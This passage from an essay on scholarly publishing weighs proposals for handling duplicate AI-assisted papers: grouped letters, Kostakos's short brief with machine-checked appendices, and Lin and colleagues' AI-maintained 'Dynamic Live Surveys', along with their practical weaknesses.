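Authors using similar models will also tend to make the same points. If 20 people ask for the biggest weakness in a trial, many will get the same correct answer, and readers need it only once. Lin and colleagues' appendix shows a similar overlap in survey papers. Those on similar topics shared under 40% of their references before 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and over 60% afterwards. An editor who judges by content can reject a duplicate, but only after someone has noticed the duplication.

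Rowe (2025), in *Publishing with purpose*, wants journals to use AI to organise discussion of published papers instead of producing more articles. A journal could use it to group 20 letters about the same error, print the point once and name everyone who raised it. That would suit letter writers who want the error corrected, but probably not those who want their own PubMed entry.

### Kostakos's 1,500-word brief

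Kostakos proposes replacing the usual paper with a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. The brief explains the idea and why it matters, and the appendix holds the methods, results, data and references. AI models recompute the statistics, rerun the code and produce a checklist, which human reviewers see alongside the brief. The reviewers ask whether the work is worthwhile, whether the approach is convincing and whether the likely gains justify the effort. A submission has to pass both the human judgement and the machine checks.

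Kostakos himself raises the main objection, that this would reward "coolness". Reviewers would grade a sales pitch, and nobody would read the methods. He replies that an exciting brief without a sound appendix would fail the machine checks, and that rerunning an analysis is a better test than a tired reviewer skimming the methods section.

That's a good reply for errors a computer can reproduce, but it is weaker for the omissions in Litvak's test. If researchers measured ten outcomes and put only the three good ones in the appendix, the code could still run perfectly. A human reviewer might have asked about the other seven, but under this proposal the reviewer would mainly read the brief.

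The format is also of little use for letters and commentaries. A typical letter is a sixth of the length of the brief and has no code to rerun. Kostakos would put an entire essay in the appendix and have the brief state its argument and why it matters. But a reviewer has to read an opinion piece's full argument to judge it, and an LLM can write an appealing brief as easily as an appealing essay.

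### Surveys that a community keeps up to date

Lin and colleagues propose replacing one-off surveys with "Dynamic Live Surveys". A researcher starts an online page on a topic and sets its scope, main questions and founding papers. An AI agent watches for new papers and adds summaries within hours. Experts then correct the summaries, reorganise the categories and compare the methods. The page records who changed what, and people who disagree about how to divide the field can develop separate versions and later vote on merging them. Contributors can earn credit through their ORCID records or as co-authors of snapshots published every few months.

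This would directly address duplicate surveys. Five people who would each have written a survey of the Model Context Protocol could instead improve one page, which wouldn't be out of date a month later.

The biggest problem is that experts have to keep working on the page, when journals already struggle to find people to review an article once. Suppose a field produces 200 papers a month and an expert needs ten minutes to check each summary. That takes about 33 hours a month for as long as the page exists, not counting the time needed to work out how the papers fit together. If the experts lose interest, the agent will go on adding text that nobody has checked, including synthesis that no source supports.

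Credit for editing a shared page may not be enough to keep contributors. A hiring committee knows how to count a single-author survey but may not know how to weigh 60 edits to a shared page. Someone who needs a publication by spring would still have a reason to have an LLM write a sixth survey.
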